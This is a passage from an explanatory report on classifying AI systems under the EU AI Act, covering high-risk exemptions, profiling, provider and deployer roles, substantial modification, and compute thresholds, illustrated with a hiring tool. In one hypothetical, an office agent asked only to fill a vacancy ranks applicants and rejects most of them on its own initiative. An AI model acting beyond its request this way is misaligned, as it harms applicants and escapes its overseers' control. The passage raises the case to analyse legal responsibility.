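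The Commission also tries to stop providers from dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. If several modules together influence decisions about individuals, an inspector should classify the combination. A vendor couldn't sell a CV reader and a ranking engine as two products, have them work together, and claim an exemption for the CV reader. A procedural function can still be exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and its outputs don't materially influence the decision. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. An inspector therefore has to see how the parts connect in practice, which a data sheet for one module won't show.

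### Profiling cancels the exemption

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data that aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

An AI system always meets the first part. An inspector can usually check the second by looking at the inputs; for example, a CV with a name on it is personal data. The third part is harder to judge. The European Commission says that simply grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but becomes so when the system is used to predict, assess or judge something about them.

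A system may profile people other than those it was built to help select. In another of the draft's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its past practice. The system stays high-risk, even though this use appears to fit the exemption for detecting patterns, because it also profiles the recruiters who conducted the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

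This exception often determines whether a tool that scores individuals is high-risk. A provider might argue at length that a suitability score is "preparatory", but it would have a much weaker argument that the score does not evaluate the person. An inspector should therefore ask about profiling first, and will often not need to consider the four exemptions.

### The provider's record

A provider that exempts its system must document the assessment before the system goes on the market. The European Commission expects the document to state the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The Omnibus kept the duty to register the system in a public EU database. In recital 22, the European Parliament and Council call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they reduced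 the information that providers must enter.

An inspector can quickly check that the entry and the document exist, but checking the reasoning takes longer because the document describes the system as the provider sees it. A market surveillance authority can evaluate the system itself, and if it disagrees with the provider's classification, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around those rules. To justify the fine, the authority would presumably need evidence of the provider's intent, such as an internal email or a series of changes to the product description.

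The Commission thinks that software which displays a candidate's unaltered employment history may fall outside Annex III, while software that sorts candidates' degrees into standard categories may fall under Annex III but qualify for an exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption has to write an assessment and register in the database, but a provider whose tool falls outside Annex III has to do neither. If an inspector searches the database for a recruitment tool and finds nothing, the provider may have broken the rules, or it may have decided that Annex III didn't cover its tool, and there may be no record of that decision.

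### What an inspector can look up

The steps in Article 6 differ a great deal in how much they leave to the inspector.

| Step | Where to look | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does an Annex I law cover the product? | The scope of each law | Little, for someone who knows the law |
| Does that law require outside assessment? | Its assessment procedures | Little, but the manufacturer's chosen procedure can mislead |
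| Does the system have a safety function? | Instructions, advertising, technical documents | Whether the stated purpose is the real one |
| Would a failure endanger someone? | Architecture and failure analysis | How likely and how serious the danger must be |
| Is the use on the Annex III list? | Instructions, advertising, the list | General-purpose tools and marginal uses |
| Does the system profile people? | Inputs and outputs | Whether an output describes or evaluates a person |
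| Does an exemption apply? | Technical documents, connections to other systems | Whether the system materially influences decisions |
| Did the provider record and register an exemption? | The provider's file, the EU database | Almost nothing |

The provider holds much of the evidence for the judgment steps. Anyone can see its advertising, but outsiders usually can't get a failure analysis or a map of how several modules interact.

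### People and models that have tried

We have little evidence on how reliably anyone can tell whether a system is high-risk. The earliest figures are from 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems that companies used or might use. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. Depending on those unclear cases, the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Legislators have since rewritten the rules, so these percentages are of historical interest.

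In the fullest study of the final Act, Schnitzer and colleagues had 78 employees use a web tool to classify AI systems from their own work. This is the tool discussed earlier, whose users struggled with the definition of an AI system. It contained a series of questions based on the Act, which two legal experts had checked, along with definitions, worked examples, links to the legal text and an expert's contact details.

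Eleven participants used the tool during video calls while at least two researchers watched. Their systems ranged from a chatbot for cybersecurity questions to software that looks for fights in train surveillance footage. The term "safety component" was especially difficult. The AI Act defines it differently from the Machinery Regulation, so an engineer who knew the older definition could apply the wrong test without noticing. Participants also found the questions easier to answer when they had a clear purpose for their system, and harder when the product was unfinished or had many functions. Ten later answered a questionnaire, and five of them agreed that they felt confident using the tool unaided.

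The other 67 worked alone. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about other EU product laws and third-party assessment. The table above lists this step as easy for someone who knows the law, but most engineers don't know the 20 laws involved. The definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. Only 9% of users opened the expert's contact details, although the group gave expert help its highest rating in the questionnaire.

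These results are about difficulty and confidence, not agreement between inspectors. The researchers saw some participants misclassify their systems, but they did not measure how many of the 78 answers were correct. The study gives good reasons to expect disagreement over safety components and product laws, but no estimate of how much. Measuring agreement would require several inspectors to classify the same documented systems separately.

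*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) also tested language models on the Act, giving 110 questions to eight AI assistants in mid-2026. Five were built for the test or for regulatory work, and three were assembled from standard components. For each question, an expert had written a reference answer and up to five criteria, and another language model graded the responses. In the simpler of two modes, the assistants met every criterion on 63% to 90% of the questions.

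The two questions the assistants failed most often were both about Article 6(3). One was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk, and the other was about systems that detect decision-making patterns. The answer key required a clear "no", but the assistants tended to reply "not necessarily". The grader scored each answer three times, giving 48 judgements per question across the eight assistants and two modes. It failed the assistants in 45 of these judgements on the first question and 43 on the second.

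The assistants' answer was better under the Commission's reading. A system that removes duplicates can be high-risk if it profiles people or forms part of a larger system that influences decisions. The draft's example of a pattern detector that profiles recruiters contradicts a flat "no" to the second question. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. The conversation they placed before each question in the harder mode even mentioned the profiling exception.

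A human reviewer agreed with the grader on all 50 decisions that the team checked. This suggests that the grader applied the key consistently, but not that the key is right. As with the shared faulty checklist, a regulator that trained its inspectors on a faulty key could get excellent agreement and wrong classifications. The test also used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Omnibus, and it consisted of questions about the Act rather than classifying systems from a provider's files.

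### The hiring tool

The vendor's scoring tool is easy to assess under Article 6. Its purpose is to evaluate job applicants, which is a use listed in Annex III. The product route doesn't apply because the tool is not a toy, a lift or any other product under Annex I. In its draft, the European Commission classifies a nearly identical tool as high-risk. That tool compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a "top 5" for recruiters, who remain free to overrule it.

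The vendor can't claim an exemption, because the tool uses personal data to assess each applicant's suitability, which is profiling. This would be true even if the recruiter spent 20 minutes on each file instead of 20 seconds. Two inspectors who agree that the tool is an AI system should reach the same answer from the vendor's brochure and a sample output.

If the tool produced a one-page summary of each application instead of a score, with the candidate's degrees, employers, dates and languages in a standard layout, the vendor could reasonably claim the exemption, write its assessment and register the tool. The Commission says that converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories may be a preparatory task, as long as the software gives them no evaluative weight.

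But suppose one line of the summary reads "relevant experience: 6 years". To produce that figure, the tool has to select which of the candidate's jobs count towards this post, whereas total years of employment would only require adding up dates. The vendor might still call this arithmetic, but a rejected applicant might call it an assessment of their experience against the job description, which the Commission puts firmly within the high-risk category, and probably profiling as well. Two inspectors could disagree, and the technical documentation would help them only if it explained how the tool selects the jobs.

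The employer could also sort the 400 summaries by that line and read only the top 40, which would restore the ranking the vendor had removed. Whether this affects the vendor's classification depends on what the vendor told its customers. If the user manual recommends sorting by experience, ranking is part of the tool's intended purpose. If sorting was the employer's own idea, the vendor's exemption may still apply, and the inspector has to ask whether the employer has become responsible for a high-risk system it did not build.

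## Who is the provider and who is the deployer?

If the vendor's tool becomes high-risk because the employer sorts the summaries, an inspector has to decide which of the two companies has the provider's duties.

### What the definitions require

Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A company that hires a contractor to write a scoring tool and then runs it under its own name is the provider, even if none of its staff can read the code. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also treat an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. These guidelines interpret the same definitions that apply to high-risk systems,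 though they are not binding and concern chatbots and synthetic content.

Article 3(4) defines a deployer as one that uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission takes authority to mean responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. A deployer doesn't need technical control, so an employer that can't change any settings in a vendor's software is still the deployer if it chose to use the software on its applicants. Employees who follow the employer's instructions are not separate deployers.

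Outsourcing can change who counts as the deployer. In one of the Commission's examples, a company commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, so the company is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, an employer that asks a recruitment agency for five good candidates is probably not the deployer of the agency's scoring tool, but an employer that tells the agency to use the tool and reject everyone below 70 points probably is.

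To identify the provider, an inspector should start with the branding on the login screen, the instructions for use and the sales material, because the definition of a provider mentions the name under which the system is supplied. Contracts show who commissioned the development and who only bought a licence. Access rights show who could change the model or the cut-off score, which helps in checking a company's account, but having an administrator's password doesn't make someone a deployer. Better evidence of a deployer's authority over the system's use is a purchase approval, an instruction to recruiters to rely on the scores, or a setting that hides low-scoring applicants.

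### Why companies contest the label

The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness (Schnurr, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, 2026). It must also complete a conformity assessment and register the system.

A deployer mainly has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* also lists an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, but only some deployers, such as public bodies, have to do one. A private retailer hiring cashiers would not normally have to.

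An employer that unexpectedly becomes a provider may therefore have to document training data it has never seen. Who counts as the provider can also affect who inspects the system. If an employer replaces a model developer as the provider of a recruitment tool, the case would normally move from the AI Office to a national authority.

### Putting a name on someone else's system

Under Article 25, other companies become providers in three situations. One is substantial modification, which has its own definition. Another is putting their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. If a payroll firm buys a CV ranker, renames it and sells it to its own customers, an inspector can see the new name on the first screen.

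Partial branding is harder to judge because Article 25 doesn't specify how much branding is enough to make an employer the provider. An employer's logo above an application form may only show whose vacancy it is. A screen might also show the employer's name in large type and "powered by" the vendor in small type.

The rule also applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* text. Suppose the payroll firm's contract leaves all the provider's duties with the original vendor. The payroll firm could cite that clause, and an inspector could rely on it to pursue the vendor. But the vendor could cite the article's next paragraph, under which the original provider "shall no longer be considered to be a provider" of that system once another company has rebranded it. In May 2026 the European Commission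 was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

### Changing the purpose

A company also becomes a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the model a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without altering the model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) also lists creating an agent to sift CVs as a way to become a provider.

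The answer is less clear if the same company gives the chat system to all its staff as an office assistant. Recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which this paper appeared, although they are not responsible for its contents.)

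This is difficult partly because a system's intended purpose comes from the provider's documents, and a deployer that changes how it uses the system usually hasn't written any such documents. An inspector would need other evidence, such as a saved prompt template, a connection to the applicant database or a training slide with instructions for recruiters to rank candidates using the assistant. If one recruiter pastes in two CVs and asks which is better, the only evidence may be a chat log.

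The purpose trigger also applies only to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If the assistant was high-risk from the start because its seller didn't consistently exclude hiring, the seller is already the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is only its deployer. This could affect many products. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose AI providers explicitly promote theirs for human resources and recruitment. Either company could therefore be the provider for the same shortlist, depending on what the AI company has put on its website.

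A clear exclusion also releases the AI company from the duty to help whoever later makes the system high-risk. The company would otherwise have to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. As a result, an employer may have to assess a system whose developer owes it no help under that rule.

Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) may offer a way around this. It separately requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, and it doesn't contain the same release. It is unclear whether an AI company that has prohibited high-risk uses could still owe help as a supplier. The company may not know that the question has arisen, because the Act doesn't appear to require a company that changes a system to notify the original provider.

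### One recruitment platform, several possible systems

So far we have assumed that the system's boundaries are known. The appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes a large organisation whose recruitment platform combines four AI components. The risk classes in the table below are the institute's. We filled in the last column by applying Article 3(3) and the name trigger.

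| Component | Who supplies it | Risk class by itself | Provider if it is a separate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | The vendor of the platform | High-risk | The platform vendor |
| Video-interview analysis | A third party, through the vendor's platform | High-risk | The third party, unless the vendor rebrands it |
| Assistant that drafts interview notes | The employer, as a plug-in using a language model | Transparency duties | The employer |
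| Dashboard summarising candidates' feedback | Another vendor, within the same platform | Low risk | The dashboard vendor |

If each component is a separate system, the employer is the deployer of two high-risk systems and the provider of one that is not high-risk. It has no provider duties for anything that scores a candidate.

An inspector could instead draw the boundary around the vendor's platform. If the vendor sells CV screening and video analysis as one recruitment product under its own name, it is the provider of the whole product. The video company becomes a supplier that must agree in writing to provide the necessary information and access. The employer is still the deployer, and its plug-in is still outside the system.

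The widest boundary also includes the plug-in, which uses data from the CV screener and the video analysis. If the plug-in only tidies up a recruiter's dictated notes, it could remain a separate system. But if it turns the two scores into "strong communicator, invite to final round", it influences the decision, and the European Commission's draft would treat the linked components as one high-risk system.

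The draft explains how to classify a combination, but its paragraphs on combined systems don't identify which company is the provider. The employer looks like the provider here because it connected the parts and put the result into service, while the vendor never sold the combination and may not know that the plug-in exists. But the employer could argue that it only added a note-taking assistant to a product whose provider already had all the duties.

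BSA, which represents companies that sell software, objects that this approach severely weakens the Act's risk-based design, because a component can lose its exemption when someone integrates it into a complex system. The group has an interest in a narrow reading, but the supplier of a harmless component can't control everything its customers connect to it. The Commission's concern about vendors splitting up their products is also reasonable.

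The appliedAI Institute advises companies to document how they drew the boundary and to check that their contracts allocate the roles clearly. An employer may take on provider duties for tools it only uses if it draws the boundary too widely, or overlook a high-risk component if it draws it too narrowly. An inspector should ask for a diagram of the data flows before reading the contracts, because a contract may cover only one of the connections.

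### General-purpose models and agents

*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a recruitment agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately. The model developer has duties for the general-purpose model, while the agent's provider and deployer have duties for the agent as an AI system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain more finely into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. An inspector has to translate those commercial roles into the Act's own terms, and one company may have several roles.

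Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold for changes to the model itself. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. An employer that tunes a large model on a few thousand past applications would use far less than that. It could still become the provider of a high-risk recruitment *system*, because the Article 25 triggers don't depend on computing power.

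Agents make the purpose trigger harder to apply because they choose some of their own steps. Suppose an employer gives an office agent access to email and the applicant database, and a manager asks it to "get the sales vacancy filled by Friday". The agent ranks the applicants and rejects most of them. Its developer didn't design it for recruitment, and the manager never asked for a ranking. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its behaviour, because nobody deliberately chose to deploy it for that purpose.

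The employer is still the agent's deployer, because it decided to use the agent and authority doesn't require technical control. It is much less certain that the employer is also the provider of a high-risk system. It gave the agent access to the applicant database and let it send email without approval, and an inspector could treat granting those permissions as choosing the agent's purpose. The employer could answer that it gave the agent the same access any office assistant would have. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers inventory an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such an inventory would help an inspector reconstruct what happened, but the inspector would still have to decide how much access amounts to a purpose.

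The transparency rules handle this uncertainty better. The European Commission accepts that an agent's provider may be unable to predict when the agent will deal with a person. The provider must therefore design the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever such contact is reasonably likely, and to identify the person on whose behalf it acts. A rejected job applicant could then at least name the employer behind the agent. There is no similar default for determining who the provider is when an agent ends up in a high-risk use.

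### What data protection law did with a similar problem

EU data protection law has long divided responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. Companies often write these labels into their contracts, but regulators don't have to accept them.

SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, regarded itself as a processor acting for the banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed payment data from SWIFT's American data centre, and SWIFT supplied it. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 10/2006 that SWIFT was a controller, though the banks kept part of the responsibility. SWIFT had gone beyond a processor's role of following instructions by making its own decisions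 about the data, including the decision to make them available for counter-terrorism. This was a regulators' opinion, not a court judgment, but the GDPR now contains a similar rule, under which a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing.

An inspector can treat "deployer" in much the same way, because authority depends on who made the decisions. If an employer's contract says that the vendor "uses" the scoring tool, but the employer's HR director ordered recruiters to work from the scores, the employer is the deployer. The definition of "provider" is more formal because it includes a name or trademark, and the rule that makes a company a provider for putting its name on a system expressly allows for contracts.

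Data protection law also allows joint controllers, which suits cases where two companies shaped the purpose together, but the AI Act has no joint providers. When Article 25 makes one company the provider of a system, the earlier provider loses that status for that system, so an inspector has to choose between them.

The roles of controller and processor don't correspond exactly to those of deployer and provider. In hiring, the employer is usually both controller and deployer, while the vendor is usually both processor and provider. If the vendor starts using applicants' CVs to improve its other products, it may become a controller for that use, but it remains the tool's provider.

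### Simple and layered supply chains

| Question | One vendor and one employer | Several suppliers, a general-purpose model or an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What fact decides it? | Whose name is on the system, and who decided to use it | Also who connected the parts and gave them their purpose |
| Where does the line fall? | Clear except for partial branding and changed uses | No threshold for staff use of an assistant or for an agent's access |
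| Who holds the evidence? | Both companies have the contract; the employer has its settings and instructions | Each company has a part, and perhaps none has all of it |
| Would two inspectors agree? | Usually | Only if they first draw the same system boundary |

Nearly all the disagreement in the right-hand column would concern the provider. Even in most layered chains, the organisation that decided to use the system is fairly easy to find. Two inspectors could agree that the employer is the deployer of the recruitment platform but name different companies as its provider.

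### The hiring tool

The vendor developed the scoring tool and sold it under its own name, so it is the provider. The employer decided to run 400 applications through the tool and read only the top 40, so it is the deployer. The recruiter worked under the employer's authority and is neither. An inspector could establish this from the licence agreement, the instructions for use and the employer's recruitment procedure.

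It is less clear who the provider is when the system produces summaries instead of scores. Suppose the vendor validly exempted this version from high-risk status and its manual doesn't recommend sorting by experience. If the employer instructs recruiters in a written procedure to sort the summaries that way and read the top 40, an inspector has good grounds to say that the employer changed the system's purpose and became the provider of a high-risk system. The grounds are much weaker if one recruiter sorted the summaries by clicking on a column heading, without instructions, although the effect on the other 360 applicants is the same.

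The employer also retrained the original scoring tool on its own past hires. That tool was already high-risk, so the purpose trigger doesn't apply. The employer has replaced the vendor as provider only if the retraining was a substantial modification.

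## Has the system been substantially modified?

The employer in the hiring case retrained the vendor's scoring tool on its own past hires. If that was a substantial modification, the employer has taken on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus does not appear to have changed the definition of "substantial modification", since the post-amendment copy of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the original wording.

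Under the European Commission's *Article 3* text, an inspector has to establish three things:

1. Someone changed the AI system after it went on the market or into service.
2. The change was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment carried out by the provider".
3. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

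A version history usually proves that a change happened and when, as long as it covers models, prompts and settings as well as code. In a hiring tool, a new prompt or a lower cut-off score can alter the shortlist as much as a new model can. If the tool stays the same but different people start applying, it hasn't been modified, even if its accuracy falls.

Inspectors are most likely to disagree about what "affects" compliance. On a narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if the system no longer meets a requirement. An inspector would then have to reassess the system to tell whether the change was substantial, but reassessment is supposed to follow from that finding. The European Commission's *Recital 128* supports a wider reading. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. Taken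 literally, that would include much ordinary maintenance.

The EU's general product rules offer a more practical test. Schnurr summarizes the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on those rules, in a rule of thumb. A change is substantial if the original risk assessment didn't cover it, or if it makes the product dangerous in a new way or more dangerous, so that the product needs extra safeguards. An inspector can check a change against the original assessment if that assessment was specific.

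Changes of purpose are sometimes obvious. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies. Ranking accountants looks like a new purpose if the vendor described the tool's purpose as "entry-level retail roles", but not if it wrote "recruitment".

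### What a substantial modification leads to

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Schnurr explains that, under the Blue Guide, the company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. For a recruitment tool, the company does the assessment itself, because the law doesn't require a notified body.

If the vendor made the change, it stays the provider and reassesses its own product. If the employer made it, Article 25 makes the employer the provider, and the vendor has to supply information and technical access. The vendor can hardly escape that duty by prohibiting high-risk uses, because its tool was high-risk from the start. As the provider, the employer can be fined for breaking the high-risk rules, and *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3%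 of worldwide revenue.

Providers of high-risk systems must have written procedures for managing modifications. Deployers have no equivalent duty, so an employer that deploys a tool may retrain it without anyone asking whether the change is substantial. An inspector who looks for the employer's reasoning may not find any.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules apply to an older system only after a significant change in its design. Recital 177 of the Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification, so whether an older system has been substantially modified can also determine whether the rules apply to it at all. But a tool sold before December 2027 may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, and an inspector would then have no original plan to compare the change with.

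### Changes the provider planned

A later change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) specifically excludes changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that these changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

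A hiring tool might, for example, adjust its weights every night according to which candidates recruiters invited that day. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so its allowance may not cover retraining that an HR manager starts by hand. Such retraining is still not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw or planned it, because the general definition excludes those changes.

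The provider's own plan therefore sets the baseline, and the wording of the plan matters a great deal. Compare two hypothetical plans for the scoring tool:

- **Plan A:** "Customers may retrain the model to maintain performance."
- **Plan B:** "Customers may retrain once a quarter on 12 to 24 months of their own applications. They must restore the previous version if ranking accuracy falls below 0.75, or if the selection rates of men and women differ by more than two percentage points on the test set."

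Plan B gives an inspector dates and numbers to check. Plan A covers almost any retraining, so a vendor that wants to spare its customers a new assessment has a strong incentive to write a plan like it. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for the provider. An inspector can challenge Plan A, because the technical documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant as it changes. But the inspector would be challenging the vendor's documentation, possibly years after the employer relied on it.

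### How the FDA handles planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers plan changes, but it reviews the plans first. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

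The FDA's guidance for AI devices recommends three parts:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes | What an inspector can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Whether the actual change is on the list |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, with acceptance criteria | Whether it ran the tests and met the criteria |
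| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | Whether the update created a risk the plan omitted |

Suppose a company sells software that flags strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanner models if the software still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The plan wouldn't cover releasing a retrained version that finds 88%, and an inspector could establish this from the test report alone.

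The AI Act lets a hiring vendor write its plan, approve it and rely on it without showing it to anyone outside the company. The FDA can refuse a plan as vague as Plan A before the first sale. The EU is closer to the FDA's approach for AI in medical devices that need third-party certification, because a notified body examines the documentation. The FDA's review takes time, and a manufacturer can't get approval for changes it can't yet describe.

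Reviewing each product's change plan separately can still miss problems that arise when one product uses another's output. Schnurr describes a hospital where System A estimates each patient's surgical risk and System C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The vendor of System A retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its change plan allows, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. System C now receives scores on a different scale from the ones its vendor tested it with, so it may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. System C itself has not changed, and the update to System A is probably not a substantial modification, so an inspector who checked each system against its own file would find nothing wrong.

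### Comparing the old system with the new

If no plan covers the change, an inspector needs evidence of what the change did. The best test is to run the old and new versions on the same applications. If the employer compares last year's shortlist with this year's, it can't separate the effect of retraining from a change in who applied.

Suppose 200 women and 200 men applied. The old version puts 19 women and 21 men in the top 40, and the retrained version puts 12 women and 28 men there. The selection rate for women falls from 9.5% to 6%, while the rate for men rises from 10.5% to 14%. Overall ranking accuracy could be the same in both versions, so a vendor that reported only accuracy would miss the shift.

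The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy, so an inspector can check whether the new version still meets the stated figure. The Act has no equivalent number for the gap between men and women. Most inspectors would probably agree that a change from 19 women to 12 affects compliance, but they could disagree about a change from 19 to 17.

This comparison is impossible if the employer overwrote the old model. Deployers must generally keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but an inspector may arrive later. Logs of past scores also can't show how the old model would have scored new applicants. The employer needs to keep a copy of the old model or have the vendor keep one.

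### Retraining, prompts and updates from upstream

Changes can happen in several parts of a system, and companies don't record all of them equally well.

| Change | Main difficulty | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous learning | The system has no single current version | Dated snapshots and the limits in the plan |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | "Fresh data of the same kind" is a matter of judgment | Training data, old and new models, test results |
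| New prompt or data source | It may take seconds and leave no trace in the code history | Saved prompts with dates and names |
| New scoring weights or cut-off | The vendor supplied the control, but may not have assessed every setting | Settings history and the permitted range |
| Update to an upstream model | The employer, and perhaps the vendor, didn't choose it | Model version used for each score |

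A one-line prompt such as "prefer candidates with unbroken employment" requires no model training, but it could still push parents and carers down the ranking, so an inspector should not treat prompt changes as trivial. In another of Schnurr's examples, an HR department uses the vendor's own interface to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. This may also change the risk, even though nobody has altered the code or the training data. The vendor probably foresaw some adjustment, since it provided the interface, but not necessarily a weight of zero for relevant experience.

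Suppose the vendor's scoring tool sends each CV to another company's language model, and that upstream developer replaces the model over a weekend. An application that scored 71 on Friday scores 58 on Monday. The employer hasn't modified the tool, so it shouldn't become the provider. The vendor is still the provider, and it chose to build on a model that another company can change. It should reassess the tool if the new model affects compliance and the vendor didn't plan for the switch in the first assessment.

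Article 25, read literally, could apply to the model developer instead, because it covers any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. That would be strange when the developer updates one model for thousands of customers and doesn't know which of them rank job applicants. Vendors can avoid much of the problem by fixing the model version in their contracts and software. An employer can detect an unannounced change by scoring the same 50 test applications every week.

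Vendors also test new versions on real users. Schnurr notes that if a vendor sends one applicant in ten to a new version, this could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems tested in those conditions have a separate procedure, which includes a test plan and informed consent.

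### What Schnurr proposes

In the June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, Schnurr argues that each change is compared with an assessed baseline under the Act, but companies update AI systems constantly and some general-purpose systems have no such baseline. The Act therefore leaves wide room for interpretation about which updates are routine.

To narrow it, the paper proposes three criteria for a change that affects compliance:

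- It adds a function that creates or increases a risk.
- It significantly affects how well the system does its job.
- It significantly affects other qualities, such as bias, robustness or interpretability.

The paper proposes supporting these criteria with numerical thresholds where feasible, and with a typology of changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation's oversight arrangements. It also suggests listing changes that count as substantial modifications and changes that do not. EU guidance on medical device software already gives examples of both, with a flowchart, and the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act covers software updates in a similar way.

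The lists would help inspectors most. "Significantly" appears in two of the three criteria, and two inspectors could disagree about it just as they do about "substantial". A list with an entry for "retraining on a customer's own hiring decisions" would settle many cases without an argument about significance. Lists go out of date, though, and Schnurr warns against rigid criteria for that reason.

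The paper's six recommendations to the AI Office are to clarify:

1. when a change affects compliance;
2. how far a purpose must change, especially within one Annex III use;
3. how the rules apply to general-purpose and agentic systems without an assessed baseline;
4. where testing and internal use end and release begins;
5. what companies in a supply chain must tell one another;
6. how the Act's terms fit with those in other product laws.

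Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the definition, so that companies don't put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. The risk is gradual drift. If 12 monthly updates each lower one group's selection rate by half a percentage point, none may look substantial, but together they lower it by six points. The paper suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. An inspector could easily apply such a rule by comparing the current version with the one the provider originally assessed, not last month's.

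The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among those the Commission has planned. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A different rule applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

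The rule appears current. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still stated it in April 2026, Schnurr cited the same guidelines in June, and nothing seems to have replaced them since. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says its approach may change.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and another company fine-tuned it with 2 × 10²². The line is one third of the original figure:

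(3 × 10²⁴) / 3 = 10²⁴ operations

The fine-tuning used 2% of that amount, so by this criterion the company has not become the provider of a new model, no matter how differently the model now behaves. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, calls the criterion a rule of thumb.

If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the developer used, the threshold for a model without systemic risk becomes one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The same fine-tuning is then at 60% of the threshold. Fine-tuning that used 5 × 10²² operations would exceed this threshold but not the one based on the developer's figure. Two inspectors with the same training log could therefore reach different answers if only one had the developer's figure.

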